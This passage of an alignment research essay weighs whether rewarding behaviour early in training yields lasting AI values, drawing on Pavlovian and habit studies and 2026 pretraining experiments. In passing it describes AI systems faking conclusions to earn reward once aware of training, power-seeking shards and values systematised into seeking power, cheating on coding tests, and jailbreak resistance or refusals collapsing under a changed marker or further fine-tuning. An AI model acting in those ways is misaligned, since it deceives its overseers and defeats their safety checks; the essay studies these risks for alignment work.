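A behaviour that has disappeared may return. The classic evidence comes from extinction, in which an animal gradually stops responding to a signal that no longer predicts food or shock. Psychologists have known since Pavlov's work on dogs that an extinguished response often returns, at least partly, after a rest, which they call spontaneous recovery. In renewal, a related effect, an animal learns to fear a tone in one chamber, loses the fear in another, and shows it again when it returns to the first. These recoveries show that extinction had not erased the original learning. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule it would have, because the signal's strength falls to 0. The chicks whose preference for their first ball came back after three days of isolation are a similar case.

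The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain renewal if it treats the second chamber as a cue with a starting strength of 0. If the tone starts at 1, each trial without a shock lowers both strengths equally, until the tone is at 0.5 and the chamber is at −0.5. These cancel out, so the animal no longer expects a shock there. When it returns to the first chamber, nothing offsets the tone's remaining 0.5, so half the fear returns. The rule can't explain spontaneous recovery, because it doesn't include the passage of time.

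Time alone doesn't change a trained network either, so spontaneous recovery has no direct equivalent in one, but renewal does. Suppose a robot learns to approach shiny patches on a white floor, and all its later training with unrewarded glass takes place on a wooden floor. It could learn that there is no reward on wooden floors, and go back to approaching glass on a white one. Later data therefore have to separate "shiny" from "diamond" in the settings where the robot will eventually act, or in settings it doesn't distinguish from them. For a language model, the format of an assistant conversation could play the same role as the wooden floor.

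Researchers can look for masking by returning a network to the conditions of its early training, or by comparing how fast it relearns the old behaviour with how fast a fresh network learns it. When models were trained first on English and then without it, their scores fell sharply on a test in which they chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences without further training. Their scores fell less on tests that began with some fine-tuning in English. Some knowledge may have survived and become usable again, but the fine-tuning also taught the models English, so the smaller drop isn't evidence of masking without a comparison with fresh models.

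### How much does the path matter?

Training is path-dependent if the order of events affects the finished system. A commenter on Turner's diamond proposal argued that the proposal relies heavily on path dependence. For it to work, the early link from "diamond" to approaching has to grow into more sophisticated planning about diamonds, while rival links that would also earn the reward fail to develop. The commenter doubted that this would happen in very large networks.

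One reason is that each weight in a larger network needs to change less, so training stays in a region where the network's error is closer to a linear function of its weights. Early steps then have less influence on later ones. The other reason is that gradient descent strengthens every input that would have helped, so a large network may rely partly on each of the explanations that fit the data, much like an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in. Such a reasoner would give ten trials with cue A alone the same weight as evidence about A whether they came first or last. Kamin's rats, by contrast, learned different fears when the same trials came in a different order.

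The argument from linearity proves less than the commenter suggests. The two-cue model is linear, yet without weight decay it preserves an early difference forever if the cues always appear together. Linearity does remove compounding, in which a strong link learns faster because it is already strong. The commenter also suggested that compounding might survive in large networks, because successful circuits could take over parts of unsuccessful ones and leave them with less and less to build on.

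Experiments have not yet established how path-dependence changes with network size. The larger models of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues stayed adaptable for longer, which favours the commenter's view, but the deeper networks in the work on critical periods were more sensitive to early training. Developers also usually train larger networks on more data, which the commenter noted as a further complication. None of these experiments measured which goal a system pursued.

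The commenter also thought it too good to be true that gradient descent should depart from ideal reasoning in exactly the way alignment needs. Turner replied that this was no reason to expect the mechanism to fail, and that effective learning algorithms may well have useful properties, especially if people's values form in the same way. But when another reader asked whether the diamond link would stop later, more alien abstractions from displacing the concept of a diamond, Turner agreed that it might not. The reader suggested that this displacement might stop only when the system wanted to keep the concept. If so, the protection would come too late for anything reward had built before the system had concepts, such as the baby's grasping reflex.

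## Whether the result is a value or a shallow heuristic

The fifth premise is that when an early behaviour survives the rest of training and a later concept connects to it, the concept works as a value, guiding new plans in many contexts. The concept might instead only trigger the old reflex in a few more situations. Sceptics think that early shaping won't produce a value even if the earlier premises hold.

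### The case for a shallow heuristic

Sceptics can argue that, because reward can't strengthen a link between behaviour and a concept the robot lacks, a robot without the concept of a diamond learns the simplest cue that works, such as a shiny patch. This cue then prevents it from learning anything deeper. On this view, the robot later learns to plan only because it is rewarded for planning in mazes and chess games, and it would have learned this equally well without the reflex towards shiny patches. The finished robot has a planner whose goals didn't come from that reflex, plus a leftover pull towards shiny things. Sam and colleagues similarly suggest that very early safety training may give language models only shallow heuristics.

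The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the heuristic contributes nothing to later abilities. In the juice story, once the grab was trained, the link from "juice behind me" to turning round grew nine times as fast, because most turns then ended in a sip. A heuristic can be a stage that produces the rewards through which concepts become connected to behaviour, even if it uses no concepts itself.

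Which rule is simplest depends on the training data. If every diamond lies straight ahead on a white floor, "approach the shiny patch" is the simplest rule that works. If diamonds also turn up behind doors, inside boxes and at the far end of unfamiliar mazes, a robot relying on reflexes would need a separate one for each case, so "choose the plan that ends at a diamond" is simpler. The robot can't learn that rule until it has the concept of a diamond and some ability to plan, but from then on a trainer can make the old reflex insufficient by placing diamonds where it fails.

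Neither answer explains how a reflex leads to a value. The rule "Turn round when there is juice behind me" uses a concept, but it still ties one action to one trigger. One commenter complained that shard theory jumps from rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" to shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other, and says little about the steps in between. This leaves a smaller version of the old puzzle of how a collection of heuristics becomes a rational agent. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial but thought it was smaller than the commenter suggested, because in the juice story, planning grows out of rules about the results of movements.

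In Turner's diamond proposal, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the robot late in training has a general way of planning, in which it drafts part of a plan, predicts what would follow and revises the draft. The diamond shard "hooks into" this process and changes plans so that they lead to more diamonds, including plans that no reward has ever reinforced. A value would do this, but the proposal doesn't explain what makes the shard hook in. Turner allows that a shard left weak by too many mistaken rewards might never connect to planning.

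### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists' standard test for whether an action serves a represented outcome is to make the outcome less valuable and see whether the action changes. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that the loss of value should directly change an animal's action only if the animal knows that the action brings the outcome and can use the outcome's current value to decide whether to act.

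Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then put the rats off the pellets by pairing the pellets with illness. The lever delivers nothing during such tests, so the rats can't learn there that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. After moderate training, rats press less for a food they no longer want than for one they still like, so they must be combining what they know about the lever with what they have since learned about the food. After extensive training, however, rats often keep pressing for the unwanted food.

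A simple model shows how this could happen without the rat forgetting anything. Let the score for pressing be

h + g × v

where *h* is the strength of the direct link from the lever to pressing, *g* is the strength of the link that runs through the expected food, and *v* is the food's current worth. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, as in the juice example. If *h* is 0.5, *g* is 2 and *v* is 1, the rat presses 92% of the time. If illness reduces *v* to 0, this falls to 62%. Now suppose repetition raises *h* to 3 and leaves *g* alone. The rat presses 99% of the time before the illness and 95% after it. The link through the food is as strong as ever, but it hardly affects what the rat does. A policy gradient that strengthened both links together would give the same result after enough repetition, because devaluing the food cancels only *g*.

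Mice in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* (2021) behaved somewhat like this. After long training, their lever pressing no longer depended on the worth of the reward. Their licking and checking for food still did, so they evidently knew that the reward had become worse.

Overtraining does not reliably produce habits, though. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, cite a long series of replications of the effect, but Rescorla and Colwill (1985) titled a paper *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed less after drinking their fill. Some had become less sensitive to devaluation since their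 fiftieth session, while others had become more sensitive.

The conditions of training may matter more than the amount. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017) found that rats became insensitive to a drop in the food's value within six sessions when a lever slid into the cage to announce each trial. De Wit and colleagues cite experiments in which rats that could choose between two responses remained goal-directed even after extensive training. Rats also tend to form habits more readily when pressing faster earns them little extra food.

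These results mostly concern behaviour that stops being controlled by its outcome, whereas the fifth premise needs behaviour to come under such control. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, observed both changes. They tested separate groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training, then retrained the last group for another 15 days. The rats were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training, but not at the start or late on. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (2020) reports a change similar to the first one in rats that approach a lever because it signals food. Their responses to the lever became sensitive to the food's worth only after extended training, though the effect on their approach behaviour as a whole was statistically marginal. These findings best support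 the idea that a heuristic can be a stage. But rats know what food is before the experiment begins, so at the start they probably lacked a connection rather than a concept.

### Failed attempts with people

De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to create habits in people by overtraining them. Only one published experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues (2009), had succeeded. In one attempt, students pressed a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist. After either 2 or 33 trials with each signal, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students it would get no more shocks. Students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

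Another attempt copied Tricomi's procedure closely. Fifty-one people pressed keys to earn M&Ms or popcorn, for either one day or three. On average, the one-day group made about 2,100 presses and the three-day group about 11,400. They then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. At the test, people pressed less for that snack than for the other, and in both groups the gap had grown by about 1.4 presses per second since training. When the researchers repeated the test with less than a second to respond, people pressed for the unwanted snack on fewer than 3 of 27 opportunities. The longer training did make people more likely to report that they pressed without having to remember to.

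De Wit and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from these failures. People in every experiment made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, and more training might have produced stronger habits. Healthy adults may also form habits but override them, which would fit the simple model if people can keep *g* large or suppress the effect of *h*. Tricomi's participants were inside a noisy brain scanner, and the stress may have made it harder for them to override their habits.

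Later work has had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) trained people through a game on their phones and found that longer training did produce habits. But the more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, although they had received more training and more rewards. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) that researchers can also mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the devaluation is too weak, since it makes sense to keep working for something one still wants a little.

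This evidence is a reason to be careful with long early reward. The language models' forgetting of their first language suggests that an early behaviour may need continued reward to survive until the right concept forms. But in rats, continued reward can make the behaviour less responsive to its outcome. A trainer could reduce this risk by varying the cues, offering several ways to reach the outcome, and making the reward depend closely on what the behaviour achieves. However, a network may not divide control as a rat's brain does, and none of these experiments rewarded a behaviour before the learner could represent the outcome.

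### Blocking the old means

Devaluation alone can't distinguish a habit from a value. Suppose a rich woman still saves every month, although she no longer wants anything the money could buy. She may be acting from habit, or she may have come to value having savings. The behaviour of the game-playing agents that kept collecting keys they didn't need is ambiguous in the same way.

Blocking an agent's usual way of getting something helps show whether it values that thing or follows a shallow heuristic, as with the rat that took a detour to its food. If the woman's bank closes, for instance, she may look for another. A trainer can test a robot the same way by putting a diamond behind a door that opens by a method the robot was never rewarded for using. This may be easier than devaluing diamonds, because a robot has no appetite to satisfy.

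In a related test, psychologists reverse the link between action and outcome so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test didn't reveal habits in people either. A detour test is also informative only if the agent can find a detour. A robot that stands still in front of a new kind of door may want the diamond but lack the skill to reach it.

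### Training an agent to think

A robot that finds its way round obstacles still has fairly simple plans. Soares argues that the diamond proposal fails when the trainer tries to make the robot intelligent. The robot never learns to think well if all its training is about diamonds, but if the trainer adds tasks that require thinking, the new rewards also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world.

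Turner points out that every task in the proposal ends with a diamond, including the chess games. With ten equally common kinds of task, rewards would strengthen the diamond shard ten times as often as a shard that helped with only one kind. This works against narrow goals, such as winning at chess, but not against general ones. Understanding the world helps with nearly every task, so rewards would strengthen a shard for it almost as often as the diamond shard. Turner accepts this, and expects the robot to acquire a power-seeking shard for the same reason. He doesn't mind if the robot also values understanding the world, so long as diamonds remain its main concern.

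The objection is harder to answer for a behaviour that came before any concept. The diamond shard already refers to diamonds when the difficult tasks begin, so each success can strengthen a link from the concept. A reflex to approach shiny patches, by contrast, produces only the last few steps of each maze, while the goals that help the robot think are active throughout.

### When the agent reflects

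Soares also expects trouble once the robot starts to think about its own values. Many human values are active only in certain situations. Most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, yet some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by caring more about distant people or by caring less about nearby ones. People also don't always side with their stronger feeling when they reflect. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group while feeling slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection may side with the unease. Soares sees no reason to expect a robot with many shards to settle on diamonds in particular.

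Turner agrees that the outcome is sensitive to how reflection proceeds, and would like a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. But he sees a straightforward reason for the diamond value to survive. If the robot considers adopting values that would lead it to make fewer diamonds, it predicts that result and rejects the plan. He also expects an agent's shards to bargain and settle on one consistent set of values, in which a strong diamond shard would keep much of the influence. A shard for mocking rivals could lose influence because it conflicts directly with other strong shards, whereas a diamond shard mostly competes with them for resources, which they can divide.

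This reply assumes a robot that already decides mainly by whether its choices lead to more diamonds. The conclusion follows quickly from that assumption, but the assumption includes the fifth premise. A reflex to approach shiny patches has no such protection because, like the baby's grasping reflex, it doesn't respond to predictions about the future. If the reflex slows the robot down by making it stop for broken glass, whatever does guide the robot's planning will favour removing the reflex. Turner's argument would protect a concept of glitter just as well if that concept had become central instead.

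Another commenter makes a similar distinction between having an urge to eat ice cream whenever one sees it and believing that eating ice cream is valuable in itself. The commenter expects a reflective agent to treat most of its shards like the urge, as arbitrary code that it has to plan around. Its lasting values would come from the few shards most closely tied to reflection, such as one for doing science or seeking power. That would make early shaping a poor way to instil lasting values, because tendencies that formed before the agent could plan are the least likely to be tied to reflection.

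Another suggestion in the same discussion is to treat reflection as one more context for training. The trainer could put the system in situations that make it reflect, then reward it for concluding in favour of diamonds. But a system capable of such reflection may also understand that it is in training, and give the conclusion that earns the reward. Turner's early rewards avoid this problem because the robot doesn't yet know about training, so its approaches reveal its actual tendencies. This is an advantage of starting early, but it applies equally to a robot that learned the concept of a diamond first.

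Reflection could also change what a value refers to, which Turner lists among his open questions. A robot that has always believed it is a single body might discover that it is a program running on a server farm, and it's unclear whether its value for being near diamonds would still activate properly.

### Value systematisation

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes another way values could change. Value systematisation happens when an agent comes to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about welfare and treat most of the other intuitions as ways of promoting it.

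The process balances simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, preserving the values and goals one already has. In a neural network, conservatism could come from gradient descent's small steps, and simplicity from training's tendency to favour simple solutions. What counts as simple depends on the concepts the agent already uses to understand the world. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematise these into a goal of gaining power over the world. One that values obedience and human morality might systematise them into a goal of doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. Ngo acknowledges that all this is very speculative.

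He thinks discussions of shards tend to overlook how much an existing value can lose in this process. Someone might value honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. This person passes the devaluation test because they stop being honest when honesty no longer serves welfare, but a trainer who had spent years rewarding honesty would hardly be satisfied. So even a shaped tendency that had become a genuine value could later become only a means to something else. Values can also become narrower. An agent that wants resources in general, but trains only where money is available, may come to want just money if that is the simpler value.

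A commenter questions why an agent would do any of this to itself. If it cares about three things and finds a simple concept that covers them all, it can plan with the concept while still caring about the original three. The commenter suspects that people do otherwise only because they forget which values were original. Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to keep unchanged. A rule against lying doesn't specify what counts as a lie, or what to do when honesty conflicts with kindness. An agent can use a broader value to settle such questions, but this changes the rule. The commenter seems right about precise preferences, such as wanting a gear to turn once a minute, and Ngo seems right about most moral ones.

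Systematisation could also help the case for early shaping, because it can let a later concept take over several older tendencies at once. In a related discussion, one participant gives the example of the fear of death. Small children find many things frightening without understanding why. When they learn about death, much of that fear seems to combine into a fear of dying, without any deliberate philosophical reasoning. If this is right, the concept of death inherits earlier reactions and becomes central to a person's motivation.

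In the same way, a child who has learned to hand back toys, wait her turn and share biscuits might later see all three as cases of fairness. With only one habit, she would have little to unify. The three together would rule out some narrower explanations, but they would still fit the rule "do what pleases adults", which may be simpler for a child who already understands approval better than fairness.

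## Language models given values early compared with late

Kamin gave two groups of rats the same trials in different orders, and the groups ended up fearing the light to different degrees. Researchers can run a similar experiment on language models by giving copies of a model the same value-laden text at different points in training. Several teams published such experiments in 2026, and their results differ on how much an early start helps.

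### The same reflections, early or late

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came closest to Kamin's design. They wrote a constitution, a set of guidelines for how an AI assistant should behave, and had a language model add short first-person reflections to ordinary pretraining documents. Each reflection appears at a random point in a document, with a special marker to show the change of speaker. In it, the assistant character considers only the preceding text in light of the constitution and cites the relevant articles.

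About 10% of the documents, or 51.4 million, received a reflection. An automatic classifier labelled half of this text harmful. The other half was a random sample of harmless text, so that the character wouldn't appear only next to harmful content. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

The main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The token-zero model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. A second model trained on the same documents without reflections, then trained on them again with reflections during midtraining. Overall, these two models trained on the same set of tokens. A third model trained on the reflections at both stages, and two baselines trained on them at neither stage. Every model then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, whose answers also followed the constitution and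 included reflections.

The clearest difference appeared on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so patients can keep taking it. The token-zero model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model and 18 points less often than a model that had never seen a reflection, so reflections in midtraining alone brought no benefit here. The token-zero model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the midtraining model and the baselines favoured learning and creativity.

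In a smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the token-zero model led the midtraining model by only about 4 points on the dilemmas. On the harder questions about the constitution, its lead grew from about 7 points in the small version to 14 in the large one. Minder and colleagues infer that small experiments may underestimate the benefit of an early start. But two sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and the larger version had both more parameters and more text, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

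The scores also come from the probabilities that the models assigned to each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. The scores therefore measure which option a model favours when it has to pick one, but not whether it would act that way over a long task.

### What else differed between the schedules

This looks like a case in which the order of learning changes the result, which the third premise requires, but the two schedules differed in more than timing. The token-zero model was trained on the reflections a few at a time, mixed in with all kinds of text. The midtraining model was trained on all of them in the final stage, when the learning rate is falling and each example tends to change the weights less.

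The token-zero model also learned to predict each document and its reflection together. The midtraining model had already learned the documents, and on the second reading it trained only on the reflections. In a separate test at the small scale, Minder and colleagues kept the reflections from token zero but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents around them. That model did little better on questions about the constitution than one with no reflections. The midtraining model may therefore have done badly partly because it learned the reflections apart from the documents. A fairer late condition would use fresh documents and train on all of their text.

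Third-person reflections and plain summaries of the documents also did little to improve the constitution score, so the improvement didn't come from the extra text itself. The first-person form seems to have been important.

The early reflections also needed suitable post-training. When the researchers replaced the constitution-based answers with the original answers from the same datasets, the token-zero model showed no advantage on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues call the missing step persona binding, in which post-training connects the assistant to the character from pretraining. The grasping reflex in the juice story similarly depends on later rewards.

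Another experiment tests inheritance more directly. The researchers chose an article of the constitution, removed every post-training example that cited it, and checked whether the finished assistant still cited it. Across five such articles, the token-zero model did so 21% as often as it did after full post-training. The baseline never did, since it couldn't have known that the article existed. Post-training had connected the assistant to a character, and the assistant gained a habit that post-training had never exercised. The published comparison doesn't include the midtraining model, so the result can't be credited to the early start. A model could also cite an article without caring about what the article protects.

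### Refusals and choices come apart

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model help with a harmful request. On eight jailbreak tests, all the models trained on reflections resisted better than the baselines, but the midtraining model did at least as well as the token-zero model.

Minder and colleagues then replaced the special marker that opens the assistant's turn in the test format with the ordinary word "assistant". Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every model, while answers to the dilemmas and the constitution questions barely changed. A refusal that depends on a marker is close to a shallow heuristic. The models' choices in the dilemmas evidently depended less on the marker.

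The researchers also suppressed the direction in the models' activations that produces refusals. This again destroyed resistance to jailbreaks and also made the answers on values worse, but the models with reflections from token zero still did better than the rest. Increasing the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% improved resistance to jailbreaks but barely improved answers to the dilemmas.

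These results are evidence against the sceptics' claim that early shaping can leave behind only shallow heuristics. They don't establish the fifth premise, because choosing the honest option in an unfamiliar dilemma requires much less than making a new plan to be honest when the usual way is blocked.

To see whether the advantage would last, the researchers trained the finished models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Every model got worse on the dilemmas and the constitution, but those with reflections from token zero kept their lead. All of them also became much less resistant to harmful requests. On one set of direct requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When the chemistry training also included 3,000 of the old safety examples, that share stayed at about 2% and the answers on values largely held up.

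The surviving lead is some evidence for the fourth premise. But 60,000 samples are very little compared with 500 billion tokens, so this was a mild test of overwriting. The chemistry training also left the models unable to answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to score them differently, which makes the size of the decline hard to judge.

### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60%

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the safety interventions began. Minder and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that earlier safety training produces more robust models, but the February 2026 version reports a more complicated result.

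The models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety interventions began at the start of training for one model, after 20% of the tokens for a second and after 60% for a third. The second and third models saw only safe text until the interventions began, and a fourth model saw only safe text throughout. The interventions consisted of harmful documents rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs, the researchers also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text.

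The best time to start the interventions depended on how the model chose its words. Under ordinary decoding, which here picks each token at random from the ten most likely, the models that started after 20% or 60% gave the fewest harmful answers, both before and after instruction training. After further training on school mathematics problems, the best start was at about 20%. The other method, SafeBeam, keeps several possible continuations at once and discards those most likely to lead to the warning tag. With this method, the model that had the interventions from the start was the safest in all three cases.

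The pattern was different again for attacks with specially optimised strings of text. Starting after 20% or 60% made the models much more robust under SafeBeam, but timing made no noticeable difference under ordinary decoding. These results are hard to reduce to a general rule about timing. SafeBeam's advantage with an early start is also partly expected, because the method relies on the tag, and a model that has seen the tag throughout training should predict it more accurately.

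Sam and colleagues suggest an explanation for the results under ordinary decoding that closely matches the sceptics' second reply. Very early safety training might interfere with the learning of basic representations and produce shallow safety heuristics. If the model already has stable concepts, what the same training teaches might connect to them and be harder to remove. They did not test this hypothesis and leave it for future work.

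The measurements of the networks' internal activity don't settle the matter. A linear probe separated harmful text from harmless text more easily in models that had started earlier, which is some evidence against early training having damaged the relevant representations. But the difference was slight without the warning tags, and with them the probe may have been detecting little more than the network's prediction of a tag. A probe also can't show whether the model's refusals use the distinction.

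Changing the starting point also changed how much safety text each model saw. The three models spent their last 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens on the mixture that included safety text, so the models that started earlier saw more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that the models with more safety text were not consistently safer, which suggests that quantity isn't the whole explanation. But quantity and timing could have opposite effects, and the experiment can't separate them. Models that started later also trained for longer on only safe text, so the delay changed what they knew about harm as well as when they learned to respond to it.

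### Documents about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that text about well-behaved AI systems could work nearly as well when added late in training as when spread throughout it. They generated news articles, textbook chapters, film summaries and other documents in which AI systems decline a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion in midtraining.

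One model was trained on such documents throughout, as about 1% of its text. Another was trained on them only in midtraining, and a third only in an extra billion tokens at the end. Each model then answered questions in which an AI chooses between an aligned action (one its developers would want) and a misaligned one. Before post-training, on the questions that had inspired the documents, a model without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on them throughout. On questions from textbooks not used to generate the documents, the rates were 40% for the model without them and 6% for the model trained on them throughout.

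Before post-training, later insertion had an even larger effect. After post-training, the model that had read the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that had read them only at the end. The first model had read about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, eleven times the second model's 500 million. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training with different random seeds, so the two-percentage-point gap may be due to chance.

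The results for models trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems are harder to explain. Before post-training, a model trained on such documents throughout was more misaligned than a model trained without them, at 51% against 45%. After post-training, it was less misaligned than the other model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, the early text gave the model a clear concept of misbehaviour, and later training determined how the model responded to it. That would favour the view that early training supplies concepts over the view that it fixes how they affect behaviour.

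Tice and colleagues found little benefit from starting early, while Minder and colleagues found a large one, and it isn't clear why. The documents Tice and colleagues used described AI systems from outside, while the reflections Minder and colleagues used were written in the assistant's own voice. Tice and colleagues also tested with questions that closely resembled their documents, even when the questions came from other sources. Minder and colleagues found the largest advantage from an early start on tests unlike the training text. Perhaps late text is enough to change behaviour in familiar situations, and early or widespread text matters more in unfamiliar ones, but neither experiment deliberately varied how familiar the situations were.

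In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI systems, a second on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, which included reinforcement learning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

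On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. The effect mostly vanished on tests that were less like the documents. In conversation tests, the copies trained on the two kinds of document scored similarly, and at least as high as the copy trained on neither. In agentic tests, such as coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. Continued reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

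This is a useful warning about text added late in training, but OpenAI didn't train any copy of the model on the documents from the start. The company suggests that the effects might last better if the documents were added earlier, and that other kinds of text, such as documents about the model's own specification, might generalise further.

### Does early text last because it came first?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that aligned models tend to return to the tendencies they had after pretraining when they are fine-tuned further. Performance on the alignment data falls quickly at first, then much more slowly once the model is near its earlier behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

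Their explanation treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. If *D* is the amount of data in one training set and Δ is how far the model's predictions move away from that set when a little new data arrives, then

D × Δ

is roughly the same for every set. A model with a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data would therefore move away from the alignment data about a thousand times as fast.

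The argument doesn't depend on the order of training, although people often take it to favour early training. The theorem concerns a model that fits all the datasets jointly, and the pretraining data have more influence because there are more of them. If the theory is right, a small amount of value-laden text at the start of training would have no special protection. The theory also can't explain the gap that Minder and colleagues found, since their early and late models learned from the same amount of text.

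Work on ordinary skills helps separate the effect of when a model sees data from the effect of how much it sees. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Christina Baek and colleagues at DatologyAI mixed 300 million tokens of specialised text, on chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs, into the pretraining of models with a billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on the same text. This reduced the final error by 0.8% to 2.0% compared with fine-tuning alone. On proofs, the model beat one three times its size that had seen the specialised text only during fine-tuning.

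A model that had already been trained on the music text 33 times in pretraining overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model trained on it for the first time. Baek and colleagues think the general text mixed in during pretraining keeps the network from memorising the specialised examples. That benefit comes from mixing the two kinds of text rather than from starting early. They recommend including specialised text as early as possible, but also report that introducing it later in pretraining works better when there is little of it.

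Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, examined what happens when later training moves to a different subject. They pretrained models of 135 million parameters on web text, post-trained them on music and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. In the main comparison, every model was trained on the music text exactly once, but the researchers varied how they split it between pretraining and post-training.

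Saving all the music for post-training gave the best results on music immediately afterwards, but models pretrained on more of it retained more after the chemistry training. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to divide the music between pretraining and post-training. In another experiment, they continued post-training on music until the models stopped improving. Models with and without early exposure then performed equally well, and a difference emerged only after the chemistry training.

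Their explanation uses a simplified network in which each feature's strength is the product of two weights, so a feature can't grow if both of its weights are zero. Suppose a feature is useful only for music. A network pretrained without any music never develops it, and in this model post-training can't create it. The network has to learn music by altering features it also uses for other things, and later training on chemistry overwrites those changes. A network pretrained on some music has a separate feature for it, which training on chemistry doesn't change.

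If the music feature has strength *β* in music text, and music makes up a share *α* of the pretraining mixture, the feature's effective strength in pretraining is *αβ*. A small share is enough if *β* is large enough to raise *αβ* above the level at which the network starts to learn the feature. For example, a strength of 20 and a share of 3% give an effective strength of 0.6, which might be enough for the network to learn the feature, whereas it never would with no music in the mixture.

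Early training could plausibly have lasting effects on values in this way too. But here the early text creates a feature and the behaviour connects to it later, so the behaviour doesn't have to come before the concept. A developer who accepted this explanation would have a reason to introduce the relevant concepts early, but no particular reason to train the behaviour at the same time.

### Were the concepts missing?

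Minder and colleagues don't report testing whether their models lacked the relevant concepts when the reflections began, and Sam and colleagues probed only finished models. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence about timing. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, they looked for four character traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B.

At each point, they had the model write about a character who showed a trait, such as wanting to harm people, and about one who showed the opposite. They subtracted the average activations for the second character from those for the first to get a direction, called a persona vector. They then added this vector to the model's activations while it answered other questions, and checked whether the answers showed more of the trait.

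Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The "evil" vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector's effect had barely emerged by the end. The early vectors also worked on the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3 at first (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). A crude version of the concept evidently formed early, and the rest of training refined it.

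If the models of Minder and colleagues learned at a similar rate to OLMo-3, "evil" was available after 2.4% of their 500 billion training tokens. By then they would have been trained on about 1.2 million of the 51.4 million annotated documents, and the remaining 50 million or so would have come after the concept existed. This estimate is rough, because their models were smaller and may have learned more slowly. For Sam and colleagues, starting after 20% of training means starting after 120 billion tokens, ten times as many as it took for "evil" to reach its full strength in OLMo-3. Their comparison between starting at 20% and at 60% therefore probably involves two models that already had the concept.

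More demanding concepts could still have been missing during the early training. A model might recognise a cruel character long before it understands why an AI should report that results were fabricated, even when those results help patients. In OLMo-2 1B, moral differences that depend on the situation became decodable later than morally loaded words did. But an experiment would have to show which concepts were absent during the early training, and none of these did.

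### Early or throughout?

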